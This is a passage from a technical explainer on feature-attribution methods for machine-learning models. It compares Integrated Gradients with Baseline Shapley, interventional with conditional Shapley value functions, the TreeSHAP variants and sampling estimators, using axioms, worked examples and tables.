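∂f′/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f/∂xᵢ at every point of the box between b and x

Then feature i's attribution per unit of change, φᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ), must be at least as large in f′ as in f. Dividing by xᵢ − bᵢ allows for features that lie below their baseline, where a steeper upward slope means a larger drop in output. If xᵢ = bᵢ, the attribution must be zero. Sundararajan and Najmi state a version that applies only when both slopes are non-negative.

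Integrated Gradients satisfies this condition because φᵢ/(xᵢ − bᵢ) is an average of slopes, none of which falls. Baseline Shapley also satisfies it, because each marginal contribution is the integral of a feature's slope along one edge of the box. When a feature is above its baseline value, slopes that are at least as large everywhere give marginal contributions that are at least as large in every context. Any rule that is consistent over subsets is therefore also consistent over slopes.

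The converse is false because slopes can rise in some places and fall in others. When x₁x₂ changes to 1.2x₁²x₂, the slope with respect to feature 2 changes from x₁ to 1.2x₁², which is lower when x₁ is below 5/6 and higher when x₁ is above 5/6. Consistency over slopes therefore does not restrict feature 2's attribution in this case, and Integrated Gradients can lower it.

The two methods do differ when we compare slopes across features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's symmetric monotonicity condition requires that if feature i's slope in one model is nowhere greater than feature j's slope in another, then i's attribution per unit of change in the feature cannot be greater than j's.

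To see why this forces an unequal split for x₁²x₂, compare it with the model x₁³/3 at the same input, (1, 1):

1. The slope of feature 2 in x₁²x₂ is x₁², and so is the slope of feature 1 in x₁³/3. Symmetric monotonicity therefore requires these two features to have the same attribution.
2. In x₁³/3, feature 2 has no effect, so feature 1 receives the whole output, which is 1/3.
3. Feature 2 must therefore receive 1/3 in x₁²x₂, and local accuracy leaves 2/3 for feature 1.

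These are the Integrated Gradients attributions. Baseline Shapley attributes one half to feature 2 in x₁²x₂ but one third to feature 1 in x₁³/3, so it violates symmetric monotonicity. In their proof, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat this kind of comparison to determine the attributions for every product of powers, then extend the result to smooth models by approximating the models' slopes with polynomials.

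### Raising a feature's value

In cost sharing, demand monotonicity means that a customer who orders more should not pay less in total. Baseline Shapley satisfies it because each marginal contribution of feature i is the model's output with xᵢ minus its output with the baseline value bᵢ, with the other features held fixed. If the model never decreases in feature i, raising xᵢ cannot lower the first output, and it leaves the second unchanged.

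The formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel shows how Integrated Gradients can fail:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂), with f(0, 0) = 0

Increasing either feature never lowers the output. The slope with respect to feature 1 is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)², which is constant along any straight line from (0, 0), so the Integrated Gradients attribution to feature 1 is this slope times x₁. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally between the features because the output is zero whenever either feature is zero. The value of x₂ is 1 throughout the table.

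| x₁ | Output | Integrated Gradients, feature 1 | Integrated Gradients, feature 2 | Baseline Shapley, each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 increases the output by half, but feature 1's attribution under Integrated Gradients falls by a quarter. This doesn't violate local accuracy, because the attributions in every row sum to the correct total, or consistency over slopes, because only the input changes and the model stays the same.

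The model's kink at the baseline does not cause the drop in feature 1's attribution. Adding 0.01 to the denominator makes the model smooth for all non-negative inputs, and the attribution still falls from about 0.249 to 0.192.

The reversal is starker for the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), again with a baseline of (0, 0). At (0.5, 1), feature 1 is smaller throughout the path, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 0.5. At (5, 1), the output is 1, and feature 2 receives all of it. Feature 1's attribution falls from 0.5 to 0 even though raising it doubled the output. Under Baseline Shapley, feature 1's attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5 for the input (5, 1), but their own definition gives 0.5 and 0.5.

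Sundararajan and Najmi consider the Integrated Gradients answer reasonable if we think of the smaller feature as the critical one. At (5, 1), a small change in x₁ has no effect. But someone comparing two explanations may misread the smaller attribution as meaning that a higher value of x₁ is less favourable.

### The theorems behind each method

Both methods belong to a much larger family. A path method adds up the slopes along a path from b to x, and the path is monotone if no feature reverses direction along it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a theorem from their 2022 paper with Tianjian Huang, *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. For real-analytic models (very smooth functions that equal their Taylor series near each point), averages of monotone path methods are the only methods that satisfy local accuracy, linearity, dummy (a feature that never affects the output gets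 zero) and non-decreasing positivity. Non-decreasing positivity means that no attribution is negative if the output never falls as features move from b towards x.

Baseline Shapley averages the M! paths that run along the edges of the box, one for each order of the features. Integrated Gradients uses only the diagonal. Any weighted average of the two methods also has the four properties, so a uniqueness theorem needs further assumptions.

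Demand monotonicity leads to Baseline Shapley. Friedman and Moulin studied cost-sharing methods that satisfy additivity and dummy in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a 1995 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1999. They found that adding demand monotonicity and scale invariance (a product's units do not affect its charge) leaves exactly the order-weighted rules, applied to the corner values. Symmetry then requires equal weights, which gives Baseline Shapley.

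As Sundararajan and Najmi restate the result, Shapley–Shubik is the only method that satisfies the following for all cost-sharing problems, apart from some technical conditions they omit:

- local accuracy, linearity and dummy
- affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units or zero point does not affect the attributions
- demand monotonicity
- symmetry, which here means equal attributions for two features with the same baseline and explained values if swapping them never changes the model's output

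A cost-sharing problem has a baseline of zero, non-negative inputs and a cost that never falls as any quantity rises. Most models do not fit this description, so Sundararajan and Najmi convert them. They shift each feature so that its baseline is zero and reverse any feature that lies below its baseline. They then add a linear function steep enough that the model never decreases. Because the attribution method is linear, they can later subtract the attributions for this function. The conversion works only if the model's slopes are bounded.

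Their corollary for models does not list local accuracy among its conditions. Without it, the corollary is false, because a method that assigns zero to every feature satisfies all the other conditions. They may have taken local accuracy for granted, since elsewhere they describe it as part of the framing of the attribution problem.

For Integrated Gradients, the equivalent requirement is called proportionality. If the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features, the attributions must be proportional to the features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where the output is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Economists call this requirement average cost pricing, which requires that each unit cost the same when all units are interchangeable. Friedman and Moulin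 found that Aumann–Shapley is the only method that satisfies additivity, dummy, scale invariance and average cost pricing, and that no method with additivity and dummy can satisfy both average cost pricing and demand monotonicity.

Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, derived Aumann–Shapley from a condition on slopes instead. His incentive argument is that if a product's marginal cost falls at every level of production, its price per unit should not rise. He proved, without assuming additivity, that Aumann–Shapley is the only "symmetric" method that satisfies this principle. "Symmetric" must mean more here than treating interchangeable products equally, because Shapley–Shubik does that and also satisfies the principle. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe Young's condition as symmetric monotonicity, which involves a comparison across features that Shapley–Shubik fails.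 Young's theorem for subsets requires only that interchangeable features be treated equally.

The original paper on Integrated Gradients claimed that it was the only path method to preserve symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a counterexample that uses a straight path when two features move equally far and a bent path when they do not. Symmetry applies only to features with the same baseline value and the same explained value, which always move equally far, so it does not rule out this method. They prove several replacement theorems, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients.

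| Conditions | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Local accuracy, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Real-analytic |
| The same four conditions, plus non-decreasing positivity | Real-analytic models and networks with max(0, ·) units |
| Local accuracy, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Real-analytic models and networks with max(0, ·) units |
| A single monotone path, affine scale invariance, symmetry | Real-analytic models and networks with max(0, ·) units |
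| Credit in proportion to exponents for products of powers, and attributions that converge when Taylor approximations replace the model | Real-analytic |

The theorems that cover networks apply only where Integrated Gradients exists. A version of symmetric monotonicity handles models with kinks by comparing the effects of small finite changes instead of slopes. In the second row, this version can replace both the original symmetric monotonicity and non-decreasing positivity.

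Sundararajan and Najmi characterise Integrated Gradients by linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, proportionality and symmetry. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's third theorem drops dummy and symmetry, and adds local accuracy and non-decreasing positivity. Their proof relies on a cost-sharing theorem restricted to non-negative charges, and non-decreasing positivity provides that restriction for models.

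### Which method to use

Baseline Shapley uses the model's outputs only at the corners. It gives the same attributions to x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (1, 1), although lowering x₁ to 0.9 reduces the first output to 0.9 and the second to about 0.00003. An analyst who wants to know how the output built up between the baseline and the input would not see this difference in the attributions.

The corners can also be unrealistic inputs. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example of an image with an all-black baseline, Baseline Shapley runs the model on mixtures of the image's pixels and black ones, while Integrated Gradients runs it on darker versions of the whole image. But a straight line between two realistic inputs can also pass through unrealistic ones, especially when the features are categories or counts. Sarpong and Commey treat the path as one of the assumptions researchers should report with their results.

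Practical limits sometimes determine which method to use. Integrated Gradients does not work for tree ensembles, because their outputs change in jumps and have no useful slopes. For neural networks, it takes much less computation than exact Baseline Shapley. The original Integrated Gradients paper reports that a few gradient calculations are enough, while exact Baseline Shapley needs about a million model outputs for an arbitrary model with 20 features.

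Proportionality is a good reason to choose Integrated Gradients when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as money from several investors. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems less natural for machine learning than for cost sharing. When a model combines age, income and debt, the features have no meaningful sum for proportionality to apply to.

Demand monotonicity matters more when people compare explanations. Suppose a lender uses a score that never falls as income rises, and two applicants differ only in income. With Baseline Shapley and a common baseline, the applicant who earns more cannot receive a lower attribution for income. Integrated Gradients can give that applicant a lower attribution, and the two could wrongly conclude that the lender penalises higher earnings. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022)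 lists demand monotonicity as a property that only Baseline Shapley has, so Baseline Shapley is the safer choice for scores of this kind.

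## Do the properties hold when missing features are filled in from data?

When missing features are filled in from data, both properties still hold for the value function v, but consistency may fail for the model itself. The uniqueness theorem applies to a fixed v, and Lundberg and Lee state their version "for a given simplified input mapping", where the mapping is the rule that turns a set of present features into a model input. If v depends on the data as well as the model, a feature's effect in the model can double while its marginal contributions to v shrink, which lowers its attribution.

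Baseline Shapley avoids this problem because it fills in every missing value from one fixed input. The interventional and conditional value functions fill them in from data, and only the interventional one keeps consistency at the level of the model.

### Two formulas for v

Let X be a case drawn at random from the data. Let x_S be the explained input's values on the known features, and let X_rest be X's values on the missing ones.

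Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Suppose we know a loan applicant's income but not her debt. The interventional value function combines her income with the debts of all applicants and averages the model's outputs. The conditional one uses only the debts of applicants with the same income.

Both formulas have the same baseline output, the model's average over the data, so a locally accurate method divides the same total among the features with either formula. The formulas differ only for sets that contain some but not all of the features.

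Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional formula. Because this formula is hard to compute, they approximate it by assuming the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional formula. If the model is also linear, they replace each missing feature with its average, which gives Baseline Shapley with the average input as the baseline.

The interventional formula requires all missing values to come from the same case. Sundararajan and Najmi show why with the model x₁x₂ and two features that are both 0 in half the cases and both 1 in the other half, so the average output is 0.5. If software draws each feature separately, the average becomes 0.25, and the attributions at (1, 1) add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

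### Two features that are always equal

We can use the same dataset to explain the input (1, 1) for the model f = x₁ + x₂ and then for a changed model, f′ = 2x₁ − x₂. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output of f and 2 to the output of f′, whatever the value of x₂, so the change doubles feature 1's effect.

| | f, conditional | f′, conditional | f, interventional | f′, interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
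| v, nothing known | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v, feature 1 known | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| v, feature 2 known | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| v, both known | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Attribution of feature 1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Attribution of feature 2** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Feature 1's conditional attribution falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while its interventional attribution rises from 0.5 to 1. Local accuracy holds in every column because the attributions add up to 1 for f and 0.5 for f′.

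The fall does not violate consistency as Lundberg and Lee define it, because their definition compares marginal contributions to v. If feature 1 is known to be 1, feature 2 must also be 1, so under the conditional formula feature 1 adds 1 on its own in f but only 0.5 in f′. It adds nothing after feature 2 in either model. Its contributions to v have fallen, so its attribution may fall too.

In this dataset, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the models 2x₁ − x₂, x₁ and x₂ give the same outputs. Their conditional attributions are therefore also the same, because these depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that occur. For f = x₁, feature 2 receives a conditional attribution of 0.25 even though the model never uses it, while its interventional attribution is 0. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this case as its main example.

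The features do not have to be exactly equal. If each is still 1 half the time and their correlation is ρ, feature 1's conditional attribution in the model ax₁ + bx₂ at (1, 1) is

φ₁ = a/2 + ρ(b − a)/4

This gives 0.5 for f and 1 − 0.75ρ for f′, so the attribution falls whenever the correlation ρ is above 2/3. For f = x₁, the unused feature receives ρ/4.

The two formulas sometimes give the same attributions for dependent features, as they do for x₁ + x₂ in the table. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the Shapley values differ in all cases except independence is therefore too strong.

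### When consistency carries over to the model

We can also state consistency for the model itself. We compare the output when feature i has its explained value with the output when it has another value from the data, holding the remaining features fixed. If this difference is at least as large in f′ as in f for every such value and every setting of the remaining features, feature i's attribution must not be lower for f′ than for f.

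Interventional Shapley values satisfy this condition. Under the interventional formula, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is an average of these differences over the same cases for both models, so it cannot fall if none of the differences falls. Under the conditional formula, learning the value of feature i also changes which cases we average over, so its marginal contribution includes changes in other features.

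Comparing slopes instead of differences can give a different answer, even when the features are independent. Sundararajan and Najmi change the model √x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂, which makes it steeper in feature 1 at every value from 1 upwards. Feature 1 is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and its explained value is 2. Its attribution falls from about 0.03 to 0 under both formulas. The gain over a case where feature 1 is 1 grows from 0.41 to 1, but the loss relative to a case where it is 3 grows from 0.32 to 1. The new attribution is sensible because 2 is the average value of feature 1. The attribution cannot fall in this way if the explained value is at least as high as every value in the data.

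Demand monotonicity, which compares two inputs to one model, also holds under the interventional formula but not under the conditional one. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100x₁ + x₂ and a dataset in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 1 adds 1 to the output, but feature 2's conditional attribution falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1, which adds 100 to the output. Feature 2's interventional attribution rises from −0.67 to 0.33.

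Neither formula guarantees symmetry at the level of the model, meaning equal credit for features that have equal values and that the model treats identically. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent. Each is either 1 or 2, but feature 1 is 2 in half the cases and feature 2 is 2 in 90% of them. At (2, 2), feature 1 receives 0.5 and feature 2 receives 0.1. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average should get more of the credit for an unusual output. Their reply is convincing because the explanation compares the input with the data, where the two features have different distributions.

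Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional attributions are not linear in the model, but their example uses different features for each model. They explain the model y² using only y, the model x using only x, and the sum of the two using both. If we use both features for all three models, y receives 11.25 in the first, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum, as linearity requires.

### The case for the interventional formula

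Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of a person from the number that someone enters into an algorithm. Income and debt may be related in the world, but we can run the algorithm with a different income and the same debt. The entered numbers cause the output but not each other. Setting some of them by hand therefore leaves the distribution of the rest unchanged, and the expected output is the interventional v(S). We can make this argument without knowing how the real features affect each other.

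Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was the right formula, and that researchers who replaced it with better estimates of the conditional formula made SHAP worse. They also compared the two formulas on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and the interventional attributions had much smaller errors. But this comparison is circular, because they measured error against αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where αᵢ is the model's weight on feature i, and this is what the interventional formula gives for a linear model.

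Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a conditional attribution can wrongly suggest that a model uses a sensitive feature its developer left out. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. The conditional formula gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

Conditional values are also unreliable when data are sparse. A simple estimate of v(S) averages the outputs of the cases in the data that match x on the known features. If every feature value of x is unique, no other case matches, so whichever feature comes first identifies x and gets the whole total. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to cause this. They tried counting cases close to x as matches, but the attributions changed with the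 definition of "close".

### The problem of impossible inputs

The interventional formula runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. In the equal-features example, the attributions for 2x₁ − x₂ rely on its outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 2 and −1. On real cases the model outputs only 0 or 1. No dataset where the two features are always equal could distinguish it from the model x₁, so the difference between their attributions comes entirely from outputs that nobody could check against such data.

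Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make this objection and test it in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. The data manifold is the set of inputs consistent with the data, and they call the conditional formula on-manifold and the interventional one off-manifold. In one experiment, they trained outlier detectors on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, all the features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detectors were always right, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. The interventional explanations failed this test a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most. The conditional ones failed far less often.

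The interventional errors arose because mixing values from a case with hidden value 0 and a case with hidden value 1 creates outliers. The model then gives high outlier scores to combinations that were meant to represent ordinary cases. The experiment is good evidence that such mixing can ruin an explanation. However, Frye and colleagues computed the conditional values from the distribution that generated the data, and an analyst would normally have to estimate that distribution.

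In their census experiment, they trained a neural network on the same income-prediction task as in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two models made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. The second model's interventional attribution for sex, averaged over the data, was zero, while the conditional attributions were similar for both models. A developer could use the same technique to hide a bias. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme attack from earlier work, in which a model relies only on a sensitive feature for real inputs but behaves differently on other inputs, which makes the interventional attribution for that feature disappear.

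Sundararajan and Najmi's fairness concern and the census experiment involve almost the same situation but lead to opposite conclusions. If two features always match, a model that uses only the second makes the same decisions as one that uses only the first. An auditor checking whether the code uses sex needs the interventional answer, which is zero, but that zero does not show that the decisions are unrelated to sex. The conditional answer is better for checking whether decisions vary with sex, although it would also be non-zero if sex were merely correlated with a legitimate reason for the decisions.

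### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between the two formulas depends on the goal. They recommend the interventional one for explaining a particular model and the conditional one for learning about the process that produced the data.

Their example of explaining a model is a lender whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten features with their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the formula, because the log odds are linear in the features, and in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is how much the prediction falls when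 that feature moves to its average. The test also assumes an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others, which real applicants often cannot do.

Chen and colleagues tested attribution as a way to learn about the data, using gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional attribution, because a relevant gene that the model had dropped could still get credit through the genes it was correlated with. Using the interventional formula with an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, gave a similar benefit. A researcher can therefore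 account for correlation in the model instead of in the explanation.

Frye and colleagues give further evidence for this use of the conditional formula. They predicted LSD use from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs, and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature closely matched that feature's conditional attribution in a single forest trained on all ten. Conditional attributions therefore measured how informative each feature was about the outcome.

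Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit, and the other features became relatively less important. Local accuracy forces some trade-off of this kind because the attributions must still add up to the same total. In the equal-features example with the model x₁, feature 1's attribution is 0.5 when it is listed alone and 0.25 when feature 2 is also listed.

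Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, apply the same model, f = x₁, in two settings. In a court, x₁ records whether a convict has reoffended before and x₂ records race. The explanation should give race no credit, to show that the model does not use it. In a hospital, x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. Michiels and colleagues think obesity should get some credit for a predicted heart attack, because losing weight could lower the patient's heart rate.

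The hospital example is an argument about causes, but the conditional formula uses only correlation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that uses causal knowledge, in which v(S) is the expected output if we could set the real features in S and let the effects spread to other features. Suppose obesity and a high heart rate always occur together, each in half of all patients. If obesity causes the high heart rate, obesity receives 0.25, as it does under the conditional formula. If the high heart rate causes obesity, or something else causes both, obesity receives 0. This matches the reason for crediting obesity much better, but requires a causal model of the features. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations are more intuitive, but use the conditional formula because causal knowledge is often unavailable.

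### The two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP is Lundberg and colleagues' fast algorithm for computing Shapley values of decision trees and tree ensembles. The interventional version uses a background dataset and the interventional formula. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) identifies this as the version described in the 2020 TreeSHAP paper. The older version, called path-dependent, needs no background data:

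1. Start at the root with a set S of known features.
2. At a split on a known feature, follow the branch that x takes.
3. At a split on a missing feature, follow both branches, and weight each by the share of training cases that took it from that point.
4. The weighted average of the leaves reached is v(S).

The path-dependent version is meant to approximate the conditional formula, but it uses the tree's own record of the data. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg what it assumes about the features, he answered that they follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Rearranging the tree can change that distribution even if the tree's outputs stay the same.

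Suppose a model outputs 1 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 otherwise. 40% of patients have both symptoms, 40% have neither, 10% have only fever, and 10% have only cough. Tree A computes this output by splitting on fever first, and tree B by splitting on cough first. We explain the output for a patient with both symptoms.

In tree A, if we know only fever, we follow the fever branch to the cough split, where 80% of the training cases have a cough, so v is 0.8. If we know only cough, we reach the fever split at the root, where 50% of all cases have a fever, so v is 0.5. The path-dependent version uses the relation between the symptoms in the first calculation but not in the second. In tree B, the two values are swapped.

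| Method | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Every row adds up to 0.6, the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.4. But the path-dependent attributions rank the symptoms in opposite orders for two trees that compute the same function from the same data. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) prove that this can happen in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, using a different pair of trees. If we multiply tree B's outputs by 1.1, fever has a larger effect than in tree A, but its attribution is only 0.165, compared with 0.45 in tree A. The path-dependent version therefore violates consistency at the level of the model.

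This is similar to the fault that Lundberg and colleagues found in Saabas values, though it disappears when the features are independent, because the shares at each split then don't depend on the path. It also agrees with Frye and colleagues' experiment on drug use, where TreeSHAP's results resembled the interventional ones except that the most predictive feature got more credit. They attribute the extra credit to trees splitting on the most predictive features first. The path-dependent version therefore does not necessarily provide conditional Shapley values.

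### Can one method serve both aims?

It would be convenient to have a method that ignores impossible inputs, as the conditional formula does, and is also consistent for the model, as the interventional one is. No locally accurate method can do both in general. Take the two equal features again, with the models x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ explained at (1, 1):

1. Feature 1 has the same effect in x₁ and x₁ + x₂, so consistency for the model requires it to have the same attribution in both. In the same way, feature 2 must have the same attribution in x₂ and x₁ + x₂.
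2. The models x₁ and x₂ have the same output for every case that occurs, so a method that ignores impossible inputs must explain them identically.
3. Together, these requirements give all three models the same pair of attributions.
4. Local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₁ + x₂, which is a contradiction.

Any method that combines the two aims therefore has to weaken something. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, weaken local accuracy. They point out that an attacker can manipulate conditional attributions as well, by changing the model where data are sparse. Their joint baseline value function starts like Baseline Shapley, by taking missing features from a baseline b, but it multiplies each output by the probability density p of that input:

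v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

Unlikely inputs then have little influence, whatever the model outputs for them. This makes Yeh and colleagues' attributions more robust, but they add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b), which is generally not the change in the model's output. Suppose a model with one yes-or-no feature always outputs 1, and the feature is 1 in 80% of cases. With a baseline of 0 and an explained value of 1, the feature's attribution is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the model's output doesn't depend on it. In the equal-features example, with a baseline of (0, 0), feature 1's attribution still falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when its effect doubles.

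*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* applies the interventional formula only to inputs close to the data. When the two features are always equal, this excludes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attributions are the same as the conditional ones.

Michiels and colleagues instead report two numbers for each feature. They split its marginal contribution under the conditional formula into a direct part and a dependence part:

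direct = E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) | x_S ] − E[ f(X) | x_S ]

dependence = E[ f(X) | x_S, xᵢ ] − E[ f(x_S, xᵢ, X_rest) | x_S ]

The direct part is the effect of setting feature i without changing what we expect of the other missing features. The dependence part is the effect of what feature i reveals about them. Averaging each part over all orders gives these results for the equal features:

| Model | Feature 1: direct, dependence | Feature 2: direct, dependence |
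|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, −0.25 | −0.25, 0.5 |
| x₁ | 0.25, 0 | 0, 0.25 |

When the model changes from x₁ + x₂ to 2x₁ − x₂, feature 1's effect and its direct part both double, and the fall in its attribution comes entirely from the dependence part. A feature the model doesn't use always has a direct part of zero. Like interventional Shapley values, the direct part is consistent for the model because it averages differences in output over a distribution that doesn't depend on the model. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that the parts are not locally accurate on their own. For 2x₁ − x₂, the direct parts add up to 0.25, but the total to explain is 0.5. The direct part also differs from the interventional Shapley value, which is 1 for feature 1 in this model.

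Researchers have not agreed on whether to use the interventional or the conditional formula. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the interventional formula as useful for sparse models and the conditional formula as useful for models with highly correlated inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional formula standard and does not consider the interventional one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial, but it reverses the positions of the researchers it cites, listing Frye and colleagues for the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi for the conditional one.

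Herren and Hahn (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, note that SHAP software users make this choice even if they are unaware of it. Since "SHAP value" can refer to either formula, and even specialists mix up the names, researchers should give the formula for v and specify which data they used to fill in missing features.

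## Do estimated attributions keep the properties of exact ones?

Usually only in part. Most estimators of the Shapley value can keep local accuracy, but fewer keep consistency, and sampling generally breaks symmetry.

Exact Shapley values need v(S) for every set S of known features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. Ten features have 1,024 sets, and 30 have about a billion. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* that even a single value of v can take a lot of computation, because it may require repeated runs of the model. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree ensembles, but for most other models software estimates Shapley values from a sample of the sets.

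### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling averages each feature's credit over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The credits from any one order add up to the correct total, so even a single order gives a locally accurate explanation. If v fills in missing features from a sample of background cases, the baseline output is the model's average over that sample, not over all the data.

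Estimated attributions are consistent if the software uses the same feature orders and background cases for both models, because averaging over a fixed list of orders is an order-weighted rule, and those rules are consistent. If the software draws new orders or background cases for the second model, the estimates may not be consistent. Suppose it explains x₁x₂ at (1, 1) using one order, in which feature 2 comes first, so feature 1 receives 1. It then explains 1.1x₁x₂ using the opposite order, and feature 1 receives 0, even though it now contributes more.

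Symmetry fails even with fixed orders, because a single order gives the whole output of x₁x₂ to the feature that comes second. The estimates equal the Shapley values on average over many draws, but one draw can give identical features different attributions.

Running each order both forwards and backwards reduces the error. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. Each order credits the interaction between two features to the one that comes second, so averaging the two orders gives each feature half. With larger interactions, the result is approximate. For a three-way AND, the order 1, 2, 3 and its reverse give (0.5, 0, 0.5), while the exact values are a third each.

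One of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples has five features. Features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, and features 3, 4 and 5 only among themselves.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

The first two estimates are exact, and the other three sum to the correct total. But the estimate for feature 4 is more than twice its exact value, and the estimates for features 4 and 5 differ by much more than their exact values do.

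### Estimating each feature separately

Software can also draw separate contexts for each feature and average that feature's marginal contributions to them. The estimates are consistent if both models use the same contexts, but they are not locally accurate. For x₁x₂, the software might draw the context {2} for feature 1 and {1} for feature 2. This is the same as removing one feature at a time, and the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.

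Liu and colleagues describe a family of estimators that save computation by using each sampled value v(S) to update every feature's estimate. It raises the estimates of the features in S and lowers the others. Suppose a model outputs x₂ and never uses x₁. We compute the outputs for the full and empty sets, 1 and 0, and give each feature half the difference. If {2} is the only other set we sample, the estimator adds v({2}) = 1 to feature 2 and subtracts it from feature 1, so feature 1 receives −0.5 and feature 2 receives 1.5. The total is correct, but feature 1 should receive 0 because it has no effect. If the model's output doubles, feature 1 still has no effect but its estimate falls to −1, so the estimator is not consistent.

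### Sampled Kernel SHAP

In practice, Kernel SHAP fits its regression to only a sample of the possible feature sets, but it requires an exact match when all features are known and when none are, so local accuracy holds at any sample size. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, note that many implementations replace this requirement with very large weights, which are numerically unstable and make the attributions' total only approximately right.

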